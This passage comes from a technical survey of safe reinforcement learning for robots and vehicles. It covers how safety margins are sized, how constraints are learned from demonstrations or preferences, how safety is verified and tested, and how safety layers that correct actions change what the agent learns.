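Other limits come from rules or from human judgement. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, give the example of a self-driving car that must obey traffic law and keep its passengers comfortable. The law sets the speed limit, but people have to decide how hard the car may brake before the ride becomes unpleasant. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that such requirements are subjective and hard to quantify, and that writing them all down by hand takes too much work. A margin for braking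 or sensor error doesn't help if the limit itself is wrong.

### Adding up a margin

Suppose a robot moves a tool towards a fixed clamp at up to 0.5 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², the controller acts every 20 ms, and the predicted position is wrong by at most 5 mm. The true limit is a distance of zero, where the tool touches the clamp. The margin has to cover the braking distance, the distance the tool travels between control actions, and the prediction error.

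- **Stopping distance.** As with the car, this is $v^2/(2b) = 0.5^2/(2 \times 5) = 0.025$ m, or 25 mm.
- **Movement between control steps.** The tool may cross the stricter limit just after a check, and it then travels up to $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ m, or 10 mm, before the next one.
- **Prediction error.** The tool may be 5 mm closer than the controller believes.

The total is

$$25 + 10 + 5 = 40 \text{ mm}.$$

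This assumes that 0.5 m/s is the top speed. If the tool could still accelerate at 5 m/s² during the step before braking, it would reach 0.6 m/s and need 52 mm. If worn brakes slowed the tool at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance would grow by about 6 mm, more than the allowance for prediction error. Each additional 20 ms of delay in the sensors or motors adds 10 mm.

Adding up the worst cases is cautious, since the largest prediction error will rarely coincide with the longest delay. A designer who accepts a small risk can combine the uncertain parts statistically and use a smaller margin. The margin still has to include the full stopping distance, because the tool travels it every time it stops.

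The margin also depends strongly on speed. The same sum gives about 16 mm at 0.25 m/s and 125 mm at 1 m/s. A fixed margin has to suit the top speed, so it keeps a slow tool needlessly far from the clamp. A barrier function like the one for the braking car already subtracts the stopping distance at the current speed. A layer that uses one needs only the other 15 mm, since adding the full 40 mm would count the stopping distance twice.

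### Margins set by hand

Dalal and colleagues chose their margins by hand. The ball's margin of 0.1 shrank its allowed region from a cube with sides of 1 to one with sides of 0.8, about half the volume, while the spaceship's margin of 0.05 left it 90% of the corridor's width. The ball's targets appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8 along each axis, so it never had to enter the margin to earn the full reward. With the same margin, a robot that has to pick up parts lying against a wall would lose reward on every attempt.

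The drifting spaceship had half the margin of the ball, even though the ball follows its commands almost at once. This may be reasonable, because the right margin depends on speed and braking as well as inertia. Under the stopping formula, a margin $m$ is enough only for speeds up to $\sqrt{2bm}$, so doubling the margin raises the permissible speed by 41%. A margin that worked in tests may therefore become too small when the policy learns to move faster.

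### Confidence bounds on a learned model

When the designer doesn't know the prediction error in advance, data can supply an estimate. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that returns both a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s,a)$, which is small near past data and large far from them. Under suitable assumptions, a factor $\beta$ exists such that, with high probability, the true outcome $f(s,a)$ satisfies

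$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

for all states and actions at once. The right-hand side can serve as the margin for prediction error. With $\beta = 3$ and a standard deviation of 2 mm, the tool needs 6 mm in familiar territory. Where the standard deviation is 15 mm, it needs 45 mm.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, use such bounds to constrain whole policies rather than single actions. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that are consistent with the data. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if the expected total cost of an episode, $J_c$, stays within the budget $d$ under the worst of these models:

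$$\max_{f} J_c(\pi, f) \le d.$$

Suppose five models predict costs of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 for a policy, and the budget is 5. The algorithm rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the budget, even though the average is only 4.2. Among the policies it accepts, it first runs those with the most uncertain outcomes. The new data reduce the uncertainty, so more policies pass. After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm starts choosing policies for their reward instead.

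With high probability, ActSafe provably keeps the expected cost within the budget in every learning episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics of a known type, Gaussian noise and at least one policy known to be safe at the start. Because the bound applies to an expected total, it limits the cost of single steps only in special cases, such as a budget of zero.

In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks with Gaussian processes, ActSafe incurred no cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the average prediction incurred costs, which is good evidence that the allowance for uncertainty prevented them. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the others.

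For robots that steer by camera images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with several neural networks and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. The networks can all be wrong in the same way, so their disagreement is not a proven bound on their error. This version also needed 200,000 steps of initial data, collected without enforcing safety. After that, it had far lower costs than the methods it was compared with, and slightly less reward than one of them.

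### Bounding the next error by past errors

*Conformal prediction* sets a margin without a statistical model of the errors. The program records the sizes of $t$ past prediction errors and sorts them. To keep the chance of a larger error below $\delta$, it takes the error at position

$$q = \lceil (t+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. If that error was 5 mm, the next one will exceed 5 mm with a probability of at most 5%. A stricter target needs more data. For $\delta = 0.02$ the program needs at least 49 errors, because with fewer the formula asks for a position beyond the end of the list.

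The guarantee requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. A heavier tool or a policy that starts to visit new states breaks this assumption. The 5% is also an average over situations, so the model could be accurate in open space and wrong mostly near the clamp, where errors matter most.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction adjusts the margin during operation. A common rule keeps a working value of $\delta$, lowers it after every error that exceeds the margin, and raises it slightly after every error that doesn't. With a target of 2% and a step size of 0.01, one error that exceeds the margin lowers the working value from 0.02 to 0.0102, which widens the margin, and 49 errors within the margin bring it back to 0.02. In the long run, about 2% of errors exceed the margin, even if conditions change. But the margin widens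 only after an error has exceeded it, so the rule can't protect the machine from the first unexpectedly large error.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) applies this to robots whose mass, friction or other properties change between episodes. Its model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of pretrained networks, and adapts without retraining by fitting the weights to the robot's recent movements. The shield works on single actions.

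1. It first compares the distance to the nearest hazard with the farthest the robot could move in one step. If the hazard is out of reach, the policy's action goes ahead unchecked.
2. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, and the model predicts the next distance for each.
3. The shield subtracts twice the conformal error bound, once for the robot's predicted position and once for the hazard's. With a bound of 5 mm, predicted distances of 4, 12 and 30 mm become −6, 2 and 20 mm.
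4. It picks at random among the highest-scoring actions with a positive score. If there are none, it executes the action with the highest score anyway.

The margin covers prediction error and the first step covers movement between checks, but neither covers stopping distance. The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, so by the time it intervenes, a fast, heavy robot could still be unable to stop before the limit. To reduce this risk, Kwon and colleagues also train the policy to avoid actions with a high long-term cost.

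Their theorem limits the average share of steps with a violation to

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ accounts for states in which the shield finds no safe action. With $\delta = 0.02$, the value in the experiments, even $\bar\epsilon = 0$ would permit 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that the error bound is correct with probability $1-\delta$ and that the safety measure changes smoothly with the state. It therefore gives a bound on the violation rate, which is much weaker than a limit at every step.

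The researchers tested two simulated robots on four tasks, with more obstacles and more extreme physical properties than in training. Combining the shield with safety training consistently gave a good balance between reward and violations, even though it had to infer the true physical properties, which the competing methods were given. The full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps and increased computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. Although the shield can adapt, the model still needed a million steps of data recorded beforehand.

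### Limits inferred from demonstrations

Sometimes an expert can perform the task safely even though nobody can write the limit down. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the limit from recordings of the expert, but safe behaviour alone reveals little about where danger begins. If the expert always stops the cart on its mark, 0.2 m from the wall, the recordings fit a limit of 0.1 m, a limit of 0.19 m or no limit at all, because the expert had no reason to go closer. If the mark is instead 0.05 m from the wall and the expert gives up reward by stopping at 0.1 m, the natural explanation is a limit of 0.1 m.

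Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turn this idea into a method. If the expert is optimal, any shorter route that the machine could have followed must break the unknown limit. Their example is a 5 × 5 grid in which each square is either safe or forbidden, giving about 33.5 million possible maps. The squares crossed in four demonstrations must be safe, which leaves 256 maps. Ruling out the maps in which a shorter route would have been safe leaves three. At least one of two remaining squares must be forbidden, but no shorter route passes through only one of them, so further demonstrations cannot show which of the three maps is correct.

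They also prove that the method can identify with certainty at most an outer shell of the forbidden region, as thick as the distance the machine can move in one step. For the tool at 0.5 m/s, that is 10 mm. A route that goes deeper crosses several unknown states, so knowing that the route is forbidden shows only that at least one of them is unsafe. When the expert minimises path length, parts of the shell along straight edges also remain unknown.

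Human experts are rarely optimal, so in a test with recorded human driving, Chou and colleagues treated a route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was more than 10% below the driver's. They gave routes with costs closer to the driver's a lower probability of being unsafe.

This method needs a known model of the machine. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the model from the demonstrations themselves. They vary the expert's actions inside the model, so no machine has to execute the variations, and treat any variation that earns more reward as evidence of a forbidden state. On five simulated tasks, their policies had 35% to 97% fewer violations than those of an earlier method that also used data from possibly unsafe policies. For a four-legged robot with a blocked area, violations fell from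 82 to 15 in 1,000 steps. The proof requires an optimal expert and a perfect model, but the experiments had neither. The designer also has to know the reward.

Several limits usually remain possible, so a method needs a rule for choosing among them. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), inverse methods look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the demonstrations. This is the permissive choice, and it would mean no limit for the cart that stops on its mark at 0.2 m. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) label only the expert's states as safe and leave the states on other high-reward routes unlabelled, because some of those may be safe too.

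Baert and colleagues first forbid everything the experts never did. A decision tree encloses the experts' behaviour in boxes, such as ranges of speed and distance, and a list of readable rules forbids everything outside them. A learning agent then tries to earn reward, and the program deletes the rules that the agent rarely breaks, on the assumption that experts avoided the regions those rules forbid only because there was nothing to gain there. A deleted rule may still have been a real limit that matters in another task. The paper's safety argument also relies on the union of boxes being convex, which is false in general and false for the paper's own example of two boxes in an L shape.

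Demonstrations of several tasks help in learning the limit, because different tasks give experts different reasons to approach it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) derives conditions under which a limit learned this way keeps an agent safe on new tasks, but its analysis leaves out the errors from using a finite number of demonstrations. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses the inferred limits to train a barrier function, which a safety layer could apply to single actions.

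### Limits inferred from comparisons

Comparing two recordings is easier for most people than driving a robot expertly. In the method of Li, Ruan and Geng, called PbCRL, people say which of two episodes they prefer on safety grounds and whether each one was acceptable. A network then learns a total cost $\hat C$ for each episode, so that the probability of preferring the first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat C_2 - \hat C_1)}}.$$

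When two episodes have equal costs, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and an episode whose cost is lower by 2 has an 88% chance. The labels "safe" and "unsafe" fix the zero point, so that acceptable episodes have a cost of zero or less.

A model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine episodes cost 10 each and one costs 200. The average is 29, well over a budget of 20. A model that assigns the last episode a cost of 40 still ranks it highest and marks it as unsafe, but puts the average at 13. PbCRL reduces this error by training the network to place unsafe episodes well above the zero point, and this gap acts as a margin on the learned cost.

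PbCRL bounds the expected total cost. A per-step layer would need more detailed labels, because a label on a whole episode doesn't show which step was dangerous. PbCRL also assumes that people's judgements are consistent and free of mistakes.

### Too strict or too lenient

Li, Ruan and Geng compared several learned limits on a simulated task with a budget of 20, in which a robot reaches goals among hazards. RLSF learns a yes-or-no cost from judgements of short segments, and PPO-BT uses the preference formula without PbCRL's correction.

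| Source of the limit | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| True cost, known to the algorithm | 23.5 | 20.7 |
| PbCRL | 23.4 | 18.5 |
| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| PPO-BT | 24.3 | 27.0 |

The overly strict limit reduced the return by about three quarters. The overly lenient one gave a return only 4% higher than PbCRL's, and its cost exceeded the budget by a third. Someone who looked only at the return would have picked the unsafe policy. Giving PPO-BT a stricter budget lowered its cost but led to a worse balance between return and cost than PbCRL's, so an extra margin didn't make up for a badly learned cost.

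Using Baert and colleagues' rules from one task in another shows the same trade-off. Experts who push a box move more cautiously than experts who only drive to a goal. When a simple robot used the rules from the pushing task to reach goals, its cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but its reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5. When a robot used the rules from the goal task to push a box, its reward stayed the same, but its cost roughly doubled, from 26.2 to 54.5.

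Errors of equal size can have very different consequences. In one experiment by Zhang, Chou and Chiu, a robot's position was not allowed to fall below −3. Their method estimated this limit as −2.05, almost one unit too high, which rules out some safe positions, while the earlier method estimated −3.99, almost one unit too low, which allows some forbidden positions.

If the possible damage has a price, a designer can compare the cost of too wide a margin with the cost of too narrow a margin. Suppose widening the tool's margin from 40 to 45 mm slows production by $300 a year and lowers the yearly chance of hitting the clamp from 1% to 0.5%. If a collision costs $20,000, the wider margin prevents an average of $100 in damage a year, which is less than the lost production. If a collision costs $100,000, it prevents $500 and is worth using. This calculation is less suitable when a person could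 be hurt. A designer would then set the acceptable risk first and look for the best performance within it.

A margin can also be so wide that the task becomes impossible. In a gap of 100 mm, a fixed margin of 40 mm on each side leaves 20 mm, so a tool 30 mm wide can't pass. Reducing the margin alone would remove protection the tool needs at full speed. If the controller also limits the speed to 0.25 m/s inside the gap, a margin of about 16 mm on each side is enough, which leaves 68 mm for the tool.

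## Verifying that the limit holds

The tool passes through the gap safely only if its brakes, sensors and software perform as the designer assumed. Several kinds of evidence can support that assumption, and papers call a system "safe" on the basis of any of them. A *proof* covers every case that a mathematical model allows, including untested ones. A *probabilistic guarantee* also relies on a model, but it only bounds the probability of a violation. A test record without violations needs no model, but it covers only the situations that arose during testing.

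The choice between a proof and a probabilistic guarantee depends on whether the uncertainty is bounded. If gusts never exceed 10 m/s, a proof can cover every gust up to that speed. But a model that describes gusts with a normal distribution sets no maximum speed, so some small chance of a violation remains. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods when nobody can put firm bounds on the errors.

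A proven safety probability can be lower than the measured one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees a safety probability of 0.98 on a pole-balancing task and 0.9 on a task where a car climbs a hill. The measured probability was 1.000 on both. The guarantee allows for bad cases that may not have come up in the tests.

A safety guarantee for a policy combined with a safety layer no longer applies if someone switches the layer off to save computing time. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee of this kind. When the researchers removed the layer from a trained quadrotor that had to stay below a ceiling, they found that the network had not learned the limit itself.

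### The inductive argument

Krasowski and colleagues base lasting safety on a short induction. Let $\varphi(s,a) = 1$ mean that a check has verified action $a$ in state $s$. The check may give this result only if every state $s'$ that could follow is within the limits and has a verified action of its own:

$$\varphi(s', a') = 1 \quad \text{for some } a'.$$

So if the system starts in a state that has a verified action, and the agent always takes one, the agent will have a verified action available at every step until the episode ends. The last state only has to be within the limits, because no action follows it.

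Approving a single unsafe action can break this chain. When Oh and colleagues replaced the simulation in their filter with a learned estimate of safety, violations rose above zero but stayed well below those of the unfiltered algorithms.

### How to verify an action

The definition of $\varphi$ refers to itself, since verifying the current action requires a verified action at the next step. A control invariant set removes this circularity, because the program only has to show that all possible next states lie in the set.

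For some shapes, this takes a single inequality per edge. Suppose one edge of an invariant set is $x + 0.5v \le 10$, where $x$ is the position in metres and $v$ the speed in m/s. The model predicts $x = 8$ and $v = 3$, which gives 9.5. The position may be wrong by 0.2 m and the speed by 0.4 m/s, so the worst case is

$$9.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 9.9,$$

and the action passes. If a disturbance could also add 0.1 m and 0.2 m/s together, the worst case would be 10.1, and the action would fail. Krasowski and colleagues used a check of this kind for a simulated quadrotor. They note that converting the invariant set into such inequalities becomes too expensive for systems with many state variables.

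Reachability analysis can also follow the possible states along a whole plan. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the final step of the proof as showing that the reachable and unsafe sets do not intersect. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the backward Hamilton–Jacobi method can handle unsafe regions of any shape, but it is impractical for more than four state variables. Methods that propagate simple shapes forwards scale much better, because for most shapes computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but they can represent only certain kinds of set.

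*Theorem proving* works with formulas instead of numerical sets. Suppose the braking car may accelerate at $A$ for one time step of length $T$ and must then still be able to stop. It needs

$$d \ge vT + \tfrac{1}{2}AT^2 + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2b}.$$

At 10 m/s, with $A = 3$, $b = 5$ and $T = 0.1$, the required distance is 11.6 m, which is why full acceleration was safe at 12 m but not at 11 m. A computer-checked proof can show that the rule works for all positive values of these quantities, whereas a numerical calculation has to be repeated for each brake strength.

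Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that turns such proofs into two monitors for agents with a finite set of actions. One monitor allows only verified actions. The other compares each observed transition with the model to detect when the model is wrong. In a later version, the system remains safe if at least one of several candidate models is correct at all times. The researchers tested both versions on adaptive cruise control.

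### Does the model cover the real machine?

A correct proof may not apply to the real car if its model leaves out something that affects braking. On a road that slopes downhill by 5%, gravity reduces the car's braking from 5 to about 4.5 m/s², so the car needs 11.1 m to stop from 10 m/s. A model that assumes a flat road predicts 10 m. The remedy is to include slopes in the model as a bounded disturbance and then test whether the bounds are wide enough.

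A model is *conformant* if its predicted set of outcomes always contains what the real system does. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (Tang and Althoff, 2024) requires the set to enclose all previous measurements. Suppose a tool's brakes are modeled as delivering between 4.5 and 5.5 m/s². The predicted stopping distance from 0.5 m/s is then 22.7 to 27.8 mm. Recorded distances of 24 and 27 mm agree with the model, but a single recording of 28.5 mm refutes it. Lowering the weakest braking to 4.3 m/s² extends the range to 29.1 mm, which makes the model conformant with all three recordings.

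Tang and Althoff automate this adjustment. Their program fits the model's parameters and the amount of uncertainty together, so that the model captures the recorded behaviour. They apply it to robots that touch objects, where motion changes abruptly at contact and the moment of contact is uncertain. In tests with two robots with three degrees of freedom each, the method produced usable models and substantially reduced testing effort.

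Recordings can refute conformance but cannot prove it, because the next run may behave differently. The fitted recordings cannot serve as a test, since the program chose the uncertainty to enclose them. The designer needs new recordings that cover heavy loads, worn parts and high speeds. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) similarly separates the data used to learn safe sets from the data used to test them. The algorithm proposes a larger safe set from one batch of runs, and the shield adopts it only if it passes a test based on a separate batch.

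### From the model to the running system

The other premises concern the system in operation. The first is that it starts in a safe state. *CALOS* includes a test of 200 episodes in which the quadrotor began far from its intended path, which it had not done in training. It exceeded its 60° tilt limit for up to three consecutive steps at the beginning, but not after it had returned to the permitted range. The test shows that a layer can recover from a bad start, but the induction doesn't guarantee recovery. A safer procedure is to use a conventional controller to bring the machine to a verified state before switching to the learned policy.

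The controller must also know the state accurately enough. If the speedometer shows 10 m/s when the car is travelling at 10.5 m/s, the stopping distance is 11 m instead of 10 m. The controller can account for such errors by checking every state consistent with the reading. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require proof that the perception system stays within its stated error bounds. Proving this is much harder for a camera than for a speedometer, because a camera may miss an obstacle entirely, which a margin of a few centimetres doesn't cover.

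A correct command can also be unsafe if it arrives late. Suppose the car coasts from 11 m to 10 m from the wall, where it must brake fully, but the next command arrives 0.2 s late. By then the car is 8 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. The program should store a fallback action after each successful check and execute it if the next command misses its deadline. According to Krasowski and colleagues, a ready-made fallback controller is the only feasible option when calculating the set of safe actions takes too long.

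The solver's answer may also be slightly wrong. At exactly 10 m, the car needs 5 m/s² of braking. If rounding gives 4.999 m/s², the car ends the step with 0.2 mm less room than it needs to stop, and a strict check finds no safe action from then on. Small numerical errors left Krasowski and colleagues' projection without a solution, so they reused earlier results or switched to a fallback controller. They also found that projecting onto the edge of the safe set often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and they suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set.

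Slack variables can hide this problem, so *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the share of steps on which the solver relaxed the safety condition. The induction fails on each of these steps, even if no accident follows.

### When the agent can only avoid fault

The last premise is that other people and machines stay within the bounds the model sets on their behaviour. A pedestrian may run faster than the model allows, or a car may pull out unexpectedly. Wider bounds make the proof cover more cases, but they may leave the agent no safe action except staying still. The alternative is to prove only passive or legal safety, and Krasowski and colleagues cite proofs of this kind for automated driving and mobile robots.

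The claim then has to be weaker too. For a mobile robot with passive safety, the designer may claim only that the robot will be at rest before any contact, provided its sensors and brakes meet their specifications. People could still be hurt, because someone can trip over a stationary robot, and stopping in a motorway lane may itself be dangerous. For a car that follows traffic rules, the designer should state which rules the proof includes and what assumptions it makes about other drivers.

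Test reports should count faults and collisions separately. If a car has 12 collisions in 10,000 trips and other drivers cause all of them, it has not violated its own limit, but its collision rate is still 0.12%. Testers should fix the rules for assigning fault before the tests, since it is tempting to blame the other driver afterwards.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a finished system completes $n$ independent episodes without a violation. If the true probability of a violation per episode is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which the chance falls to 5%:

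$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound per episode |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

After 1,000 episodes without a violation, the violation rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean an average of 1.5 violations a day for a machine that performs 500 episodes a day. One violation in those 1,000 episodes would raise the upper bound to about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million episodes without a violation.

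Many published tests are much smaller. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 100 independent episodes for each configuration, so even if no episode had a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 3%. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters* reports a violation rate of 0.000 for balancing a pole on a cart, compared with 23% of steps for the same algorithm without a filter. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it comes from three trained policies with ten final test episodes each, so several per cent of episodes could still contain violations.

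The calculation assumes that the system no longer changes and that the test episodes resemble those in actual use. It also has to count episodes rather than time steps, because consecutive steps are not independent. A thousand episodes of 100 steps therefore count as 1,000 trials, not 100,000.

Testing one trained policy also gives little evidence about the next training run. Dalal and colleagues saw no violations with ten random seeds, but by the same formula, up to 26% of new runs on the same task could produce one. With five seeds, the bound is 45%. A proof that applies to every run is much stronger evidence here, provided its premises hold.

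Conformance tests can use the same formula. If a model encloses all of 300 new, independent recordings, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of similar runs would fall outside it. A proof based on that model covers every modelled case, but the evidence that the model covers the real machine is still statistical.

A clean record may also be no evidence that the learned policy is safe. In one experiment in the paper on recovery-based shielding, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the system. The system still achieved perfect safety and the maximum reward for staying "healthy". A test report should therefore include how often the safety layer intervened.

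### Tests on other people's benchmarks

Krasowski and colleagues compared verified methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds. The verified methods had no violations, while the unprotected algorithms still had them after their performance levelled off. This confirms that the software worked as intended, but it is weaker evidence of safety on real machines, because the simulated disturbances came from the same bounded set that the proof assumed.

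In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues tested layers without such proofs. They ran each of nine simulated robots through five combinations of tasks and hazards, 45 setups in all. The linear safety layer had a cost limit of zero and learned its cost model from data that the robot collected without protection during the first third of training. The table compares it with TRPO, the same learning algorithm without any safety method. The costs are averages per episode at the end of training.

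| Task and robot | Reward, TRPO | Reward, with layer | Cost, TRPO | Cost, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals, three-joint arm | 19.9 | 4.2 | 23.9 | 0.5 |
| Reaching goals, drone | 19.6 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Reaching goals, four-legged robot | 59.4 | 24.1 | 8.0 | 46.0 |
| Pushing a ball, four-legged robot | 13.4 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 47.8 |
| Pushing a ball, six-joint arm | 1.1 | −220.2 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
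| Defending an area, drone | −241.6 | −371.8 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The linear layer lowered the cost in 30 of the 45 combinations and raised it in the other 15. It brought the cost to zero only for the drone in the last row, where it had the lowest reward of the eight methods tested on that task. The Unrolling Safety Layer, which had done far better than the linear layer in its developers' own tests, also raised the cost in 15 combinations and never brought it to zero.

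These results are consistent with the inductive argument, because neither layer satisfies its premises. According to the survey of state-wise methods by Zhao and colleagues, the linear layer's guarantee assumes linear costs, and the four-legged robot's costs aren't linear. The comparison shows that adding a layer can make a robot less safe. Each figure is an average over only two random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

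Two papers from 2026 tested other researchers' shields as baselines. In the one on recovery-based shielding, model predictive shielding had a measured safety probability of 1.000 on four tasks, including pole balancing and avoiding an obstacle. The probability was as low as 0.811 on one of these tasks for an algorithm that only adjusted a penalty.

Filters based on control barrier functions did worse in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). On four continuous control tasks, they allowed an average of about 44, 13, 877 and 17,502 violations, compared with 99, 24, 262,756 and 17,825 for a penalty method. They therefore prevented nearly all of the penalty method's violations on the third task but very few on the fourth. The researchers were promoting a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the filters carefully, but an engineer who applies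 a published filter to a new machine may get similar results.

Simulators can also leave out conditions that would violate a proof's assumptions. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind GUARD, has no structured way to add disturbances, and that some researchers doubt the reliability and reproducibility of several third-party test environments. A useful independent test would vary brake strength, sensor error and computing delay up to the bounds assumed in the proof, and then beyond them to see how the system fails.

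## How correcting actions changes what the agent learns

When a safety layer corrects an agent's actions, it also changes the data the agent learns from. When the cart is 0.3 m from the wall, its highest safe speed is 0.4 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.9 m/s, the layer lowers it to 0.4 m/s, so the agent receives a reward for a command it didn't propose. What the agent learns from this step depends on how the layer picks the safe command and which of the two speeds the program stores.

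### Projection, replacement and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort verified methods into three groups. *Projection* executes the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed. *Replacement* executes a safe action that need not resemble the proposal. It may come from a fallback controller, such as one that stops the cart, or be drawn at random from the safe set. *Masking* restricts the policy so that it can only choose safe actions.

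With a finite list of actions, a mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the others. For continuous actions, a mask could similarly cut off the unsafe part of the policy's distribution. Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the policy's range until it fits inside the safe set. Their formula requires the policy's range and the safe set to be boxes with the same centre. The cart's commands run from −1 to 1 m/s, and at 0.3 m from the wall the safe ones run from −1 to 0.4. The mask could therefore use only the range from −0.4 to 0.4, and the cart could not reverse faster than 0.4 m/s even though doing so would be safe.

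Suppose that at this distance the policy draws its proposed speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. About 31% of the proposals are then unsafe.

| Method | Effect on the proposals | Average executed speed |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | unsafe ones all become exactly 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Replacement by stopping | unsafe ones all become 0 | 0.14 |
| Replacement by a random safe speed | unsafe ones spread evenly from −1 to 0.4 | 0.04 |
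| Masking by cutting off | every safe speed becomes 1.45 times as likely | 0.20 |
| Masking by shrinking | every speed falls to 40% of its value | 0.12 |

With projection, nearly a third of the data comes from a single speed, the one that takes the cart to the edge of the strip. The agent therefore explores the edge of the safe set far more than its interior. A fallback controller also concentrates the data on its own action. Random replacement spreads exploration over the whole safe set, but it often sends the cart backwards when the policy's command would have moved it forwards. Shrinking keeps the shape of the distribution but affects every command, including those already safe.

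The methods also need different amounts of information. Replacement needs only one safe action, so a fallback controller is enough. Projection needs an optimisation problem that always has a solution, and masking needs a description of the whole safe set, or at least a large part of it.

### Which action goes into the memory

After the agent's proposed speed of 0.9 m/s is corrected to 0.4 m/s, the cart is 0.1 m from the wall and the reward is −0.1. The program can store this step in four ways.

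- **The proposed action.** The record says that 0.9 led to a reward of −0.1. This is true of the cart and the layer together, and the critic learns what the policy's own outputs are worth while the layer is on.
- **The executed action.** The record says that 0.4 led to a reward of −0.1, which is true of the cart itself. The critic then receives no data about speeds above 0.4, so its estimates there are extrapolations.
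- **The proposed action with a penalty.** The program also subtracts something from the reward because the layer had to intervene.
- **Both.** The program stores one record with the executed action and another with the proposed action and the penalty.

The choice of which action to store matters most for *on-policy* algorithms, which assume that the current policy produced the data. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, compares how likely the stored action is under the old and new policies. With projection, the cart moves at exactly 0.4 m/s in 31% of cases, but a normal distribution gives no single speed such a high probability. Storing the executed action therefore breaks PPO's assumption. An *off-policy* algorithm such as DDPG should be less affected because it can learn from actions that its current policy would not have chosen.

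Krasowski and colleagues tested these options in the benchmark with the pendulum and the quadrotor. On the quadrotor, averaged over five learning algorithms, random replacement led to more reward than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection. Storing the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, probably because replacement moves the action further from anything the policy would output. Both methods worked best with a penalty, and a constant penalty for each intervention was enough. It led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, and the agents even received more reward than the unprotected algorithms did on average.

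Based on this experience, Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. The benchmark was an early comparison of all three methods, but its evidence for this advice is limited. Both tasks involved balancing near a point well inside the safe set, and averaging over five algorithms can hide that a method works very well with one of them. Later work explains why projection does badly with some algorithms and how to improve it.

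### Different proposals, identical outcomes

At 0.3 m from the wall, proposals of 0.5 and 0.9 m/s both become 0.4. The cart ends up in the same place and receives the same reward. *Action aliasing* is this mapping of many unsafe proposals to one executed action, so that the agent can't tell their outcomes apart. If the program stores proposals, an accurate critic gives every speed above 0.4 the same value:

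$$Q(s, 0.5) = Q(s, 0.9) = Q(s, 0.4).$$

DDPG changes the actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, but here the estimate is flat. An actor that outputs 0.9 in every state therefore gets no signal to slow down. It drives the cart to the edge of the strip, where the highest safe speed is zero, and keeps it there. The cart commits no violations, but it stays 0.1 m from its mark and receives a reward of −0.1 at every step.

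A penalty on the squared size of the correction gives the critic a slope. With a weight $w$, the reward becomes

$$r - w\,\|a - a_{\text{safe}}\|^2.$$

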